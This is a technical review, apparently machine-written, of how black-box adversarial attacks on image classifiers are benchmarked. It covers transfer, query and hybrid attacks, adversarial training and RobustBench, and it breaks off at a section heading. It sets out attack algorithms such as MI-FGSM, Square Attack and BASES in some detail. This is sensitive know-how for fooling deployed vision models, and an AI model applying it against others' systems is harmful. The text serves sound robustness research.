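# Evaluating black-box attacks on defended and out-of-distribution image classifiers

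## Black-box attacks and the standard test

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and a change too faint for a person to notice can make such a network return a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can compute how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the network runs on someone else's machine, and the attacker can at most send pictures and read the answers. The black-box setting is closer to how companies deploy their models, and many papers have studied it. In their survey *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) counted 164 black-box attacks.

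The usual test runs an attack on an undefended network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and allows fairly large changes to each picture. Many attacks succeed on almost every picture under these conditions, so their success rates differ by only a few pictures in a thousand. The rates differ more on harder targets, but whether the attacks keep the same ranking is an open question.

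The target is the network under attack. A surrogate is a network that the attacker has full access to and uses to prepare images for the target. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) outlines how black-box attacks developed. The 2014 paper that introduced adversarial examples in computer vision also studied whether they transfer from one network to another. Early black-box attacks relied on this transfer alone, which proved unreliable. From 2017 on, other attacks assumed that the target returns a score for every class and used those scores to estimate its gradients. This required no surrogate but a great many queries. Since 2019, hybrid attacks have combined surrogates and queries.

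### The budget and the success rate

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label and $f(x)$ for the label the classifier returns. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong and that stays close to $x$:

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value move by up to 16 in either direction. A value of 120 could become anything from 104 to 136, whereas a budget of 4/255 would keep it between 116 and 124. Some experiments instead use the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest hardly change.

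An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, such as "school bus" for a photograph of a cat. This is much harder because only one wrong label counts as success, out of 999 on ImageNet.

The attack success rate is the share of pictures on which the attacker reaches the goal. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write it for a set $A$ of altered images as

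$$\mathrm{ASR}(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x'_i \in A} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x'_i) \neq y_i\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula asks whether the classifier had the picture right before the attack. Other authors do ask. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, count for query attacks only the pictures that the target first labels correctly, and Lord and colleagues select such pictures beforehand.

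Whether the success rate covers all pictures or only correctly labelled ones hardly matters for a good classifier, but defended classifiers are often not very accurate. One ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) that Zheng and colleagues use as a defended target labels 64.02% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. It gets about 360 of 1,000 such pictures wrong without any attack, so an attacker who changes nothing scores 36% on Wang and colleagues' formula. If one attack fools 32 of the 640 remaining pictures and another fools 64, their success rates are 5% and 10% among correctly labelled pictures, but 39.2% and 42.4% over all pictures. The second rates look similar even though one attack fools twice as many pictures as the other. In general, if $a$ is the accuracy without attack and $s$ is the success rate on correctly labelled pictures, the rate over all pictures is $(1-a)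 + a\,s$, provided that the pictures already labelled wrongly stay wrong.

### How the attacks work

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the altered picture on their own machine and sends it to the target only when it is finished. The simplest transfer attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the surrogate's loss $L$, which grows as the surrogate gives the true label less probability, and the gradient of $L$ with respect to the picture. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry's sign shows which way to move that value to raise the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget $\epsilon$ at once. The iterative version, I-FGSM, divides the budget into $T$ steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ and recomputes the gradient after each step.

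More steps make the attack stronger on the surrogate and often weaker elsewhere. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, Wang and colleagues measured 49.2% for FGSM on the surrogate itself and 54.6% on VGG-16, another convolutional network. I-FGSM reached 99.6% on the surrogate but only 36.5% on VGG-16, because the picture had come to exploit peculiarities of the one network. Momentum is the standard remedy. The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running direction $g$ and repeats two operations, starting from $g_0 = 0$ and $x'_0 = x$:

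$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x'_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x'_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x'_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

Each step scales the new gradient to unit size and adds it to a fraction $\mu$ of the old direction. The picture then moves one step along the signs of the sum, and $\Pi$ clips any change that exceeds the budget. After $T$ steps, the attacker sends the picture to the target. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced the method, the accumulated direction steadies the path and carries it past poor local maxima. With $\mu = 0$, the method is the same as I-FGSM. In Wang and colleagues' run, adding momentum raised the rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%.

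*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) introduced TI-FGSM, an important variant for attacking defended models. The idea is to optimise one perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of the picture, so that it depends less on the exact regions the surrogate relies on. Because computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, TI-FGSM computes one gradient and blurs it by convolving it with a fixed kernel before taking the sign. The blur can be added to any gradient attack, including MI-FGSM. Combined with random resizing of the input, the method fooled eight defences at an average rate of 82% with pictures made on four ordinary networks.

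Query attacks need no surrogate. If the target returns scores, the attacker can follow the margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$\Delta(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x').$$

The classifier mislabels an image once the margin falls below zero. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) lowers the margin by random search. The attacker picks a square at a random position, shifts the values inside it to the edge of the budget, queries the target, and keeps the change if the margin has dropped. Otherwise the attacker discards the change and tries another square. The squares start large and shrink on a schedule fixed in advance (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022), and the perturbation uses the whole budget at every step. The method computes no gradient, so it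 also works on networks with gradient masking, whose gradients are useless to an attacker even though the networks are not robust.

When the target returns only labels, the attacker has no margin to follow. A small change almost always leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Label-only attacks therefore start from a picture that the target already misclassifies but that differs from the original by far more than the budget, and they work back towards the original. The first of them, the Boundary Attack, walked at random along the border between right and wrong labels. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports that SignFlip improves on it by a large margin. SignFlip uses the fact that under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the signs of the changes matter more than their exact sizes. *RobustBlack*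 (2024) outlines its loop, in which the attacker shrinks the perturbation slightly by projecting it onto a smaller $\ell_\infty$ ball, flips the signs of a few randomly chosen entries, and queries the target for the label. If the label is still wrong, the smaller perturbation becomes the new starting point. The attack succeeds when the perturbation fits inside the budget. Because the search is local, a poor starting picture can ruin the whole run.

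Hybrid attacks combine surrogate models with queries to the target, and BASES, from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), needs unusually few queries. The attacker gives each of several surrogates a weight. An inner loop takes gradient steps on the weighted sum of their losses to produce one picture, which the attacker sends to the target as a query. An outer loop changes the weights, makes a new picture and keeps whichever weights brought the target closer to the wanted label. The search therefore has one dimension per surrogate, perhaps 20 in total, while a search over pixels has well over 100,000. Targeted attacks fooled a wide range of models over 90% of the time with as few as three queries. The attacker's machine does more of the computation instead. On a consumer graphics card, one picture took about 2.4 seconds with 4 surrogates, 9.6 seconds with 10 and 18 seconds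 with 20. The surrogates must also be diverse, because the attacker can only reach pictures that some weighting of them produces.

### Defended classifiers and how RobustBench ranks them

The most common defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training picks the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

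$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Finding the inner maximum is itself an attack, and nobody can do it exactly for a large network. Trainers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes as I-FGSM from a random starting point, with clipping to keep the result within the budget. The outer minimisation then updates the network on the perturbed images. Training this way takes more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, an ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of the validation images correctly, compared with 64.02% for one trained against a budget of 4/255 and 54.53% for one trained against 8/255.

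Claims of robustness have often been wrong, since a defence can look strong when the attacks on it are weak. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard meant to correct this. It defines robust accuracy as the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that share exactly is intractable, so RobustBench runs strong attacks and reports the share of pictures still labelled correctly. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet.

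AutoAttack, the attack behind the ranking, runs four attacks in a fixed sequence. The first two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong label, and the last, Square Attack, is the only black-box attack of the four. Each attack runs only on images for which the earlier ones failed. RobustBench admits only classifiers that such a fixed procedure can evaluate reliably, so it excludes those that have zero gradients, involve randomness or solve an optimisation problem for every input.

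The leaderboard ranks defences, and its figures also help interpret black-box results. Suppose a network classifies 64% of clean pictures correctly and 35% under AutoAttack. An attacker with full knowledge of the network can then fool 29 of every 64 correctly labelled pictures, or 45%. A black-box attacker with the same budget should seldom do better, so fooling 30% of those pictures is a strong result against this network, though it would look weak against an undefended one.

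### Two benchmarks and their targets

BlackboxBench ranks attacks rather than defenses. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations of 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the query attacks use 1,000 validation images, one from each class, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under 8/255. Untargeted attacks may make 10,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks may make 100,000 because with fewer queries most of them would fail on every image. Transfer attacks use a different set of 1,000 images, the "ImageNet-compatible" set from a 2017 competition, and the untargeted ones have the same $\ell_\infty$ budget.

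BlackboxBench includes several defended targets. For query attacks on ImageNet, these are three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and two defences that act while the classifier is in use: RND, which adds random noise to the input, and AAA, which alters the returned scores to mislead an attacker. For transfer attacks, they are a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B, all adversarially trained at 4/255. However, the headline comparison of query attacks shows only an undefended ResNet-50, and the headline figure for a transfer attack is an average over 17 targets, 14 of them undefended. A transfer attack that gained ten points on every defended target and lost three on every other would therefore have a lower average.

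Wang and colleagues' benchmark, from February 2026, covers only transfer attacks. It uses the same 1,000 ImageNet-compatible pictures, raises the budget to 16/255, and by default generates every adversarial picture on one ResNet-50, in ten steps for untargeted attacks. The targets are seven other undefended networks and five defences: an adversarially trained network; HGD and NRP, which clean the picture before classifying it; randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies; and DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it again with a diffusion model. RobustBench's rules would exclude the last two because they rely on chance, so the two projects test rather different things.

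Testing every attack under one protocol showed that several gradient attacks published after VMI-FGSM, a 2021 refinement of the momentum method, transfer less well than it does. Wang and colleagues attribute this to earlier papers comparing new attacks with weak baselines. Their table also gives a first answer to the question of order. The column "MI-FGSM with blur" is the translation-invariant variant, which uses the same momentum steps as plain MI-FGSM and differs only in the blur. Figures are success rates in per cent over all 1,000 pictures.

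| Target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 99.6 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 46.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 38.9 |
| ViT | 7.5 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| PiT | 11.7 | 22.5 | 16.5 |
| Visformer | 14.4 | 26.2 | 23.2 |
| Swin | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 39.7 | 40.6 | 41.7 |
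| HGD | 5.9 | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| NRP | 42.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| DiffPure | 8.7 | 13.3 | 32.3 |

Over the seven undefended targets other than the surrogate, plain MI-FGSM averages 34.3% and the blurred version 31.1%. Over the five defences, the order reverses, with averages of 31.5% and 37.7%. Most of the reversal comes from DiffPure and HGD. The overall averages, 38.3% and 38.8%, obscure this difference. They also include the first row of the table, where the attacker has full access to the network and the attack is therefore not black-box.

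### Why the scores bunch at the top

Nearly every attack succeeds in the experiments of Lord and colleagues. Their method, GFCS, takes a surrogate's gradient at the current picture and tries a step along it, then a step the other way if the first fails. It keeps whichever step moves the target's scores towards an error. If no surrogate's gradient helps, GFCS weights a surrogate's class scores at random and tries the gradient of the weighted sum, repeating this with new weights until a step helps. This fallback searches only directions that change the surrogate's class scores. For Inception-v3, that reduces the search from the picture's 268,203 values to 1,000 dimensions.

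Lord and colleagues tested GFCS and its rivals without a target label, on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per target network, with up to 10,000 queries each and an $\ell_2$ bound equivalent to a typical change of about 8/255 per pixel value. Using one surrogate, GFCS broke VGG-16 on 99.90% of the pictures with a median of 6 queries, ResNet-50 on 99.85% with 4, and Inception-v3 on 98.60% with 18. Every full method in the comparison succeeded on between 95.10% and 100% of the pictures. The word "easy" in the paper's title refers to this combination of a simple algorithm, very high success and few queries. Transfer alone, without the fallback, was less successful, and the rates with one surrogate fell to 58.55%, 75.90% and 38.25%, respectively.

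Lord and colleagues suggest that the surrogates and targets learned similar features because they all learned the same task from the same pictures. They leave open whether this stops being true for some networks, and remark that finding such networks would mean finding ones that really do respond differently from one another. Their experiments could not settle the question because all three targets were undefended and trained on ImageNet. The test is also lenient in other ways, since it counts any wrong label as a success and allows 10,000 queries for a method that typically needs six. Suya and colleagues likewise found that almost all attacks approach 100% success on standard models given enough queries, and called for harder settings.

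When attacks have equal success rates, researchers compare the number of queries they need. Query counts separate attacks better, but they are sensitive to tuning. On ResNet-50, P-RGF needed a median of 62 queries and its successor, ODS-RGF, needed 33. When Lord and colleagues ran P-RGF with ODS-RGF's default parameters, its median fell to 16. Suya and colleagues reversed another result by giving both attacks the same surrogates. ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates, had averaged 1,242 queries, against 2,317 for Square Attack, which does not. Suya and colleagues first tried a plain transfer attack from those surrogates, then used Square Attack only on the images where the transfer failed. This combination averaged 117 queries with a 100% success rate.

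Success rates near 100% also run into simple statistics. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ pictures, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

In the table above, I-FGSM scores 99.6% on the surrogate and MI-FGSM scores 99.9%. These are white-box scores, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair of rates this high. With 1,000 pictures, the standard errors are 0.20 and 0.10 percentage points. If the two samples were independent, the 0.3-point difference would have a standard error of 0.22 points, so it is well within what chance could produce. I-FGSM failed on four pictures and MI-FGSM on one. Because both attacks used the same pictures, a paired comparison is sharper, but only slightly. Even if MI-FGSM's one failure was among I-FGSM's four, the attacks differ on only three pictures, and three fair coin tosses all land the same way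 a quarter of the time. On VGG-16, the same two attacks score 36.5% and 57.9%, a difference of about ten standard errors.

This is a ceiling effect, in which rates so close to 100% hide real differences. It also occurs in genuine black-box results. Two of the strongest attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OPS and DeCoWA, which both compute gradients over many distorted versions of the input, reach 98.8% and 98.7% on VGG-16, a difference of one picture. The gap is much larger on defended models, where OPS scores 60.9% to DeCoWA's 50.5% on the adversarially trained network and 88.9% to 41.3% on DiffPure.

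### The floor, and a measure of order

A target can also be too hard. If every attack fails on nearly every picture, the success rates crowd together at the bottom and their order is again mostly noise. This is a floor effect. When the success rate counts all pictures, the floor is near the share that the classifier mislabels without an attack. The adversarially trained row of the table seems to be such a case. I-FGSM scores 39.7% there and 7.5% on the undefended ViT. Adversarial training is unlikely to make a network five times easier to fool, so most of the 39.7% is probably pictures that the network mislabels anyway. The rates of the three attacks in that row span two percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each, so they are too close to distinguish the attacks. Comparing which pictures each attack fooled the network on might distinguish them.

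For comparing two orders as a whole, a common measure is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Go through all pairs of attacks. A pair is concordant if the same attack wins on both targets and discordant if the winner changes. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ attacks, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for a complete reversal. On MobileNet-v2 the three attacks in the table rank MI-FGSM first (53.4%), the blurred version second (46.9%) and I-FGSM last (33.6%). On DiffPure the blurred version leads (32.3%), followed by MI-FGSM (13.3%) and I-FGSM (8.7%). I-FGSM loses to both others on both targets, which makes two concordant pairs, and the remaining pair changes places, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 \approx 0.33$.

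Only the order of the success rates affects $\tau$, not their size. If every attack lost half its successes on the harder target, $\tau$ would still be 1. This makes it the right measure for separating a change of order from a general fall in success. However, it treats a swap between two attacks the same whether their success counts differ by one image or by hundreds, so when success rates are close to 0% or 100%, it largely measures noise. Comparisons of only a few attacks also need caution, because three attacks have only six possible orders, and two unrelated rankings of them will agree completely one time in six.

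## Targeted attacks, smaller budgets and robust targets in one study

Success rates near 100% can hide the differences between attacks, and Suya and colleagues make the most direct case for harder tests. They argue that results from easy settings are a poor guide to how attacks compare in hard ones, where attacks matter most. On a conference poster about the paper, they call untargeted attacks on ordinary models "mostly solved". In one of their side experiments in this setting, the first query of Square Attack, which is only random noise, fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 on about 35% of the pictures.

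Their main experiments use transfer attacks and vary how hard the target is and how long each attack runs before its success is measured.

### Eleven attacks on six targets

Suya and colleagues collected 20 attacks that extend I-FGSM and plotted 11 of them, chosen for their wide range of running times. The 11 include I-FGSM itself and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. NI-FGSM also uses momentum, but computes the gradient at the point where the momentum is about to carry the image. VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM correct the gradients of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM with gradients from nearby points. SMI-FGSM steadies the gradient with information from different regions of the image, and SMIMI-FGSM adds momentum to that. EMI-FGSM averages gradients along the previous direction, Admix-FGSM blends a little of another image into the input, and ODS-FGSM favours directions that make the outputs more varied. The paper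 does not define MIDI-FGSM, but the name suggests momentum combined with "diverse inputs", which means random resizing and padding.

All the attacks used the same four undefended surrogates: DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The ordinary targets were DenseNet-201, Inception-v3, ResNet-101 and VGG-19. The two robust targets were Inc-v3adv (an adversarially trained Inception-v3) and IncRes-v2ens (a robust version of the larger Inception-ResNet-v2). The test set was 100 random ImageNet validation images that every target labels correctly, so the attack success rate on unmodified images is 0%.

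The budget was 16/255 unless stated otherwise. Untargeted attacks changed each pixel value by a tenth of the budget per step, and targeted attacks by a fortieth. In the timed runs, each attack ran for 30 minutes on each batch of five pictures, and Suya and colleagues measured its success on the target after every step. At that rate, 100 pictures take ten hours per attack, which may be why the sample is so small.

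### What happened on the harder targets

Suya and colleagues made the test harder in three ways. They ran targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, on Inception-v3. They halved the budget for untargeted attacks on the same network to 8/255, and they ran untargeted attacks at the full budget on Inc-v3adv. With the smaller budget, some attacks succeeded on fewer than 60% of the images. On Inc-v3adv, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. Suya and colleagues report similar trends for targeted attacks.

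A gap of 30 points is too large to be due to chance. With 100 images, the standard error of a rate near 50% is five points. The best and worst of 11 equally good attacks would differ by about 16 points on average if each were tested on its own independent sample, and by less if they shared the same images.

There is some reason to expect a smaller budget to disturb the order less than the other two changes. For small perturbations, the loss is roughly linear:

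$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x), \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 .$$

The best perturbation is then the FGSM step, and halving $\epsilon$ halves its gain in loss without changing its direction. A targeted attack follows the gradient of a different loss, and adversarial training changes the network under attack, so both change the useful directions. This is only an approximation, and Suya and colleagues don't report a measure of rank agreement that could test it.

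The results do show that the best attack can differ from one hard setting to another. SMIMI-FGSM did well in most of them, including against the robust target Inc-v3adv, but VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM both beat it against IncRes-v2ens, another robust target. Suya and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether a new attack does well everywhere until they have tested it in diverse and hard settings.

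The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the reversal, which the paper shows only as a distance between curves. Suppose two attacks disagree on 12 of the 100 pictures. One of them would have to win at least 10 of the 12 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 about 4% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM are also closely related, so their two wins are not independent evidence.

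A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the plots comparing the 11 attacks shows the easy setting, an untargeted attack on an ordinary network at the full budget. The plots show that attacks differ on hard targets, but not whether they rank differently on easy ones. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows this comparison for five attacks that compute gradients over transformed copies of the picture. Two of them, OPS and DeCoWA, appeared earlier. Of the others, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture, L2T learns which transformations to combine, and STM changes the picture's style. The figures are success rates in per cent.

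| Attack | Untargeted, Inception-v3 | Targeted, Inception-v3 | Targeted, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 98.7 | 27.3 | 45.2 |
| DeCoWA | 94.2 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| BSR | 90.8 | 15.1 | 0.0 |
| L2T | 90.7 | 79.4 | 0.2 |
| STM | 88.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

For these five attacks, the untargeted ranking on Inception-v3 did not predict the targeted ranking on the same network. Of the ten pairs of attacks, five keep their order between the first two columns and five swap, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 0. Two of the pairs differ by only one or two pictures in a thousand, but without them the split is still even, at four each. The untargeted rates span about 10 points and the targeted ones 64. L2T is fourth in the untargeted ranking but leads the targeted one by 52 points. This supports Suya and colleagues' argument better than their own plots do, although five attacks are few and the targeted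 runs took 300 steps instead of 10.

The last column reports a test that combines two difficulties. Four of the five attacks succeed on at most two pictures in a thousand, which is a floor effect. The exception is OPS, which strangely scores higher on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary Inception-v3. That figure should be reproduced before anyone relies on it.

### Equal steps or equal time

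Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, conventionally ten for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks have no settled number, and Suya and colleagues took 40 from the paper that introduced MI-FGSM. They object to fixing the number of steps because an attacker wants the highest success rate within the time available, however many steps that takes.

The difference matters because some attacks do far more work per step. VMI-FGSM is an example. Wang and colleagues define its correction as

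$$V(x') = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\nabla_z L(z, y)\big] - \nabla_{x'} L(x', y),$$

where $z$ is a random point near $x'$, and the attack adds $V(x')$ to the ordinary gradient. The two copies of $\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)$ then cancel, so the attack follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Estimating that average from 20 points takes about 20 times as many gradient computations per step as I-FGSM needs.

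Let $s_A(n)$ be the success rate of attack $A$ after $n$ steps, and let $c_A$ be the time one step takes. An equal-step comparison uses $s_A(n)$ and $s_B(n)$, while a comparison at equal time $t$ uses $s_A(t/c_A)$ and $s_B(t/c_B)$. The two comparisons rank the attacks the same way if both success rates have stopped changing by the points compared, but they can differ if either attack is still improving.

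In Suya and colleagues' targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM at equal numbers of steps, even after 100 steps. But MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast, so it can take about 200 steps in the time SMI-FGSM takes 100, and it did better at equal running time. MIDI-FGSM and Admix-FGSM performed similarly at equal steps but differed much more at equal running time.

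Stopping early can also exaggerate a difference. After 40 steps on DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM had succeeded on fewer than 20% of the images, compared with about 75% for SMIMI-FGSM. With longer runs, MIDI-FGSM rose to between 70% and 80% and SMIMI-FGSM to about 85%, which narrowed the gap from more than 55 points to between 5 and 15. MIDI-FGSM took less time to reach 70–80% than Admix-FGSM took to run its first 40 steps.

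Suya and colleagues therefore recommend running each attack until its success levels off and comparing attacks by the computing resources they use, such as running time. But running time depends on the graphics card and on how well someone has written the code. They ran one experiment at a time on one machine to keep the timings consistent, and they acknowledge that counting operations instead would have merits too. They also used batches of five so that every attack would fit in the card's memory. This may have favoured attacks that need more memory, since the others could have handled more pictures at once and might have finished sooner. Reporting the number of gradient computations alongside the time would make results easier to compare across machines.

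The ranking of query attacks can also reverse depending on whether they are compared by number of queries or by running time. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on an ordinary Inception-v3. BayesOpt fits a statistical model to the target's answers and uses it to choose each new query, which takes a lot of local computation. RayS uses a simpler search and runs much faster. BayesOpt succeeded more often when queries were few, but RayS succeeded more often given the same running time. When the target returned full scores, Square Attack beat a version of BayesOpt on both measures.

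### When should a transfer attack stop?

A transfer attacker cannot see the success rate on the target and has to decide when to stop from results on the surrogates. In Suya and colleagues' runs, the natural rule of stopping once the image fools all the surrogates would have ended the attack much too early. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and kept rising.

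The surrogates' loss is a finer signal because it keeps changing after every surrogate has been fooled. Suya and colleagues tracked it for SMIMI-FGSM. In the targeted attack on DenseNet-201, the loss kept falling slightly after success on the target had begun to level off, somewhere between 500 and 750 seconds. Waiting for the loss to settle would have wasted time but done little other harm. On Inc-v3adv, success peaked at around ten steps. After that, fewer images fooled this robust target, even though the surrogates' loss, which an untargeted attack tries to raise, kept growing until the end of the 30 minutes.

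The likely reason is that the attack overfits to features that the four undefended surrogates share with each other but not with a robust network. The peak may also come near step ten partly because the steps are large. Each untargeted step moves a pixel value by 1.6/255, so a value that moves the same way every time reaches the 16/255 limit after exactly ten steps, and the attack can then only reduce or reverse the change. The DenseNet-201 results suggest that step size is not the full explanation, since a targeted attack there can reach the limit after 40 steps, yet MIDI-FGSM made most of its progress later. A run on Inc-v3adv with smaller steps would help settle the matter, but Suya and colleagues do not report one.

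The early peak also complicates the advice to run every attack until its success levels off. If other attacks behave as SMIMI-FGSM does on Inc-v3adv, a fast attack takes more steps past its peak in 30 minutes than a slow one does. Comparing them at 30 minutes would then penalise the faster attack, the opposite of what happened on DenseNet-201. Using each attack's best point on the curve would not solve this, because finding that point requires the target's outputs, which a transfer attacker does not have. It would also overstate the success of attacks whose results fluctuate, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. A fairer procedure would choose the number of steps on one set of networks and measure success on another.

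Suya and colleagues leave the stopping problem open. They advise against relying on success or loss on the surrogates and call for a measure that better predicts success on the target.

### How hard the robust targets were

Both robust targets date from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, and Suya and colleagues do not report how either performs under white-box attack. Their results cannot be placed on RobustBench's scale, and a 30-point spread on Inc-v3adv might not carry over to a stronger defence.

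A comparison with Wang and colleagues suggests that it might not. Six of the 11 attacks also appear in the newer benchmark: I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and Admix. Their success rates on the adversarially trained network range only from 39.7% to 43.6%. Correcting these rates for pictures that the network mislabels without any attack changes little. If those pictures stay mislabelled under attack, the spread among the rest is at most $3.9/0.603$, or about 6.5 points. The spread would be that large only if all of I-FGSM's 39.7% were mislabelled without an attack, leaving 60.3% labelled correctly.

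Wang and colleagues generated these images on one surrogate instead of four, but that does not seem to explain the difference either. When they ran MI-FGSM on four convolutional surrogates at once, its success rate on the adversarially trained network rose only from 40.6% to 43.4%. The other five attacks, including SMIMI-FGSM, may account for some of the larger spread on Inc-v3adv. Still, the most likely explanation is that Inc-v3adv was the easier target.

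The newer figures also show that a robust target is not always the better test, since it is better only if it spreads the attacks' success rates further apart. Across all 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, success rates span 10 points on the adversarially trained network, from 39.7% to 49.7%, and 74 points on the undefended Inception-v3, from 17.7% to 91.4%. MEF, the most successful attack on Inception-v3, ranks fourth on the adversarially trained network with 47.6%, about two points behind the best. With 1,000 pictures and a standard error of 1.6 points on each rate, that change at the top could be noise.

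Undefended targets can also resist transfer attacks. All four of Suya and colleagues' ordinary targets are convolutional networks, like their surrogates, and this similarity makes transfer easier. Wang and colleagues also attacked vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. With four convolutional surrogates, MI-FGSM succeeded on 32.2% of the pictures against an undefended ViT and 65.3% against an undefended Swin. Attacking such targets was therefore not "mostly solved" with MI-FGSM, although OPS has since reached 90.6% on ViT with a single surrogate.

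Another limitation is that Suya and colleagues tested harder targets only with transfer attacks. A robust target may affect query attacks differently, because a query attack adjusts to the outputs of the network it is attacking.

### Which recommendations the 2026 benchmark follows

Suya and colleagues ask researchers to include targeted attacks, small budgets and adversarially robust targets. Wang and colleagues meet two of these requests by reporting separate results for targeted attacks and testing every attack on five defences. But they keep the budget at 16/255 throughout, so their results cannot show whether the attacks would rank differently at 8/255 or at the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

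The benchmark does not follow the advice on running time. It gives untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted attacks 300, however long a step takes. The 300 steps should bring targeted attacks closer to levelling off than the 40 that Suya and colleagues started from. For untargeted attacks, the step size of 1.6/255 matches theirs, and 10 steps is about where SMIMI-FGSM peaked on Inc-v3adv. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks succeed by computing gradients over many copies of the image, and they ask researchers to report the computation used in future work. Their tables list only success rates, so a reader cannot tell how much of an attack's lead over I-FGSM comes from a better method and how much from extra computation.

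## Surrogates that match the target's defence

*RobustBlack* tested black-box attacks on some of RobustBench's defended ImageNet models. Against one of the strongest, a transfer attack that crafted its images on an ordinary network succeeded on fewer than 1% of them. The attacks may be too weak for such targets, but the choice of surrogate may also explain the low success rate, since an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can have different weaknesses. Repeating the same attack with a defended surrogate is one way to test this.

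### Nine attacks on 163 targets

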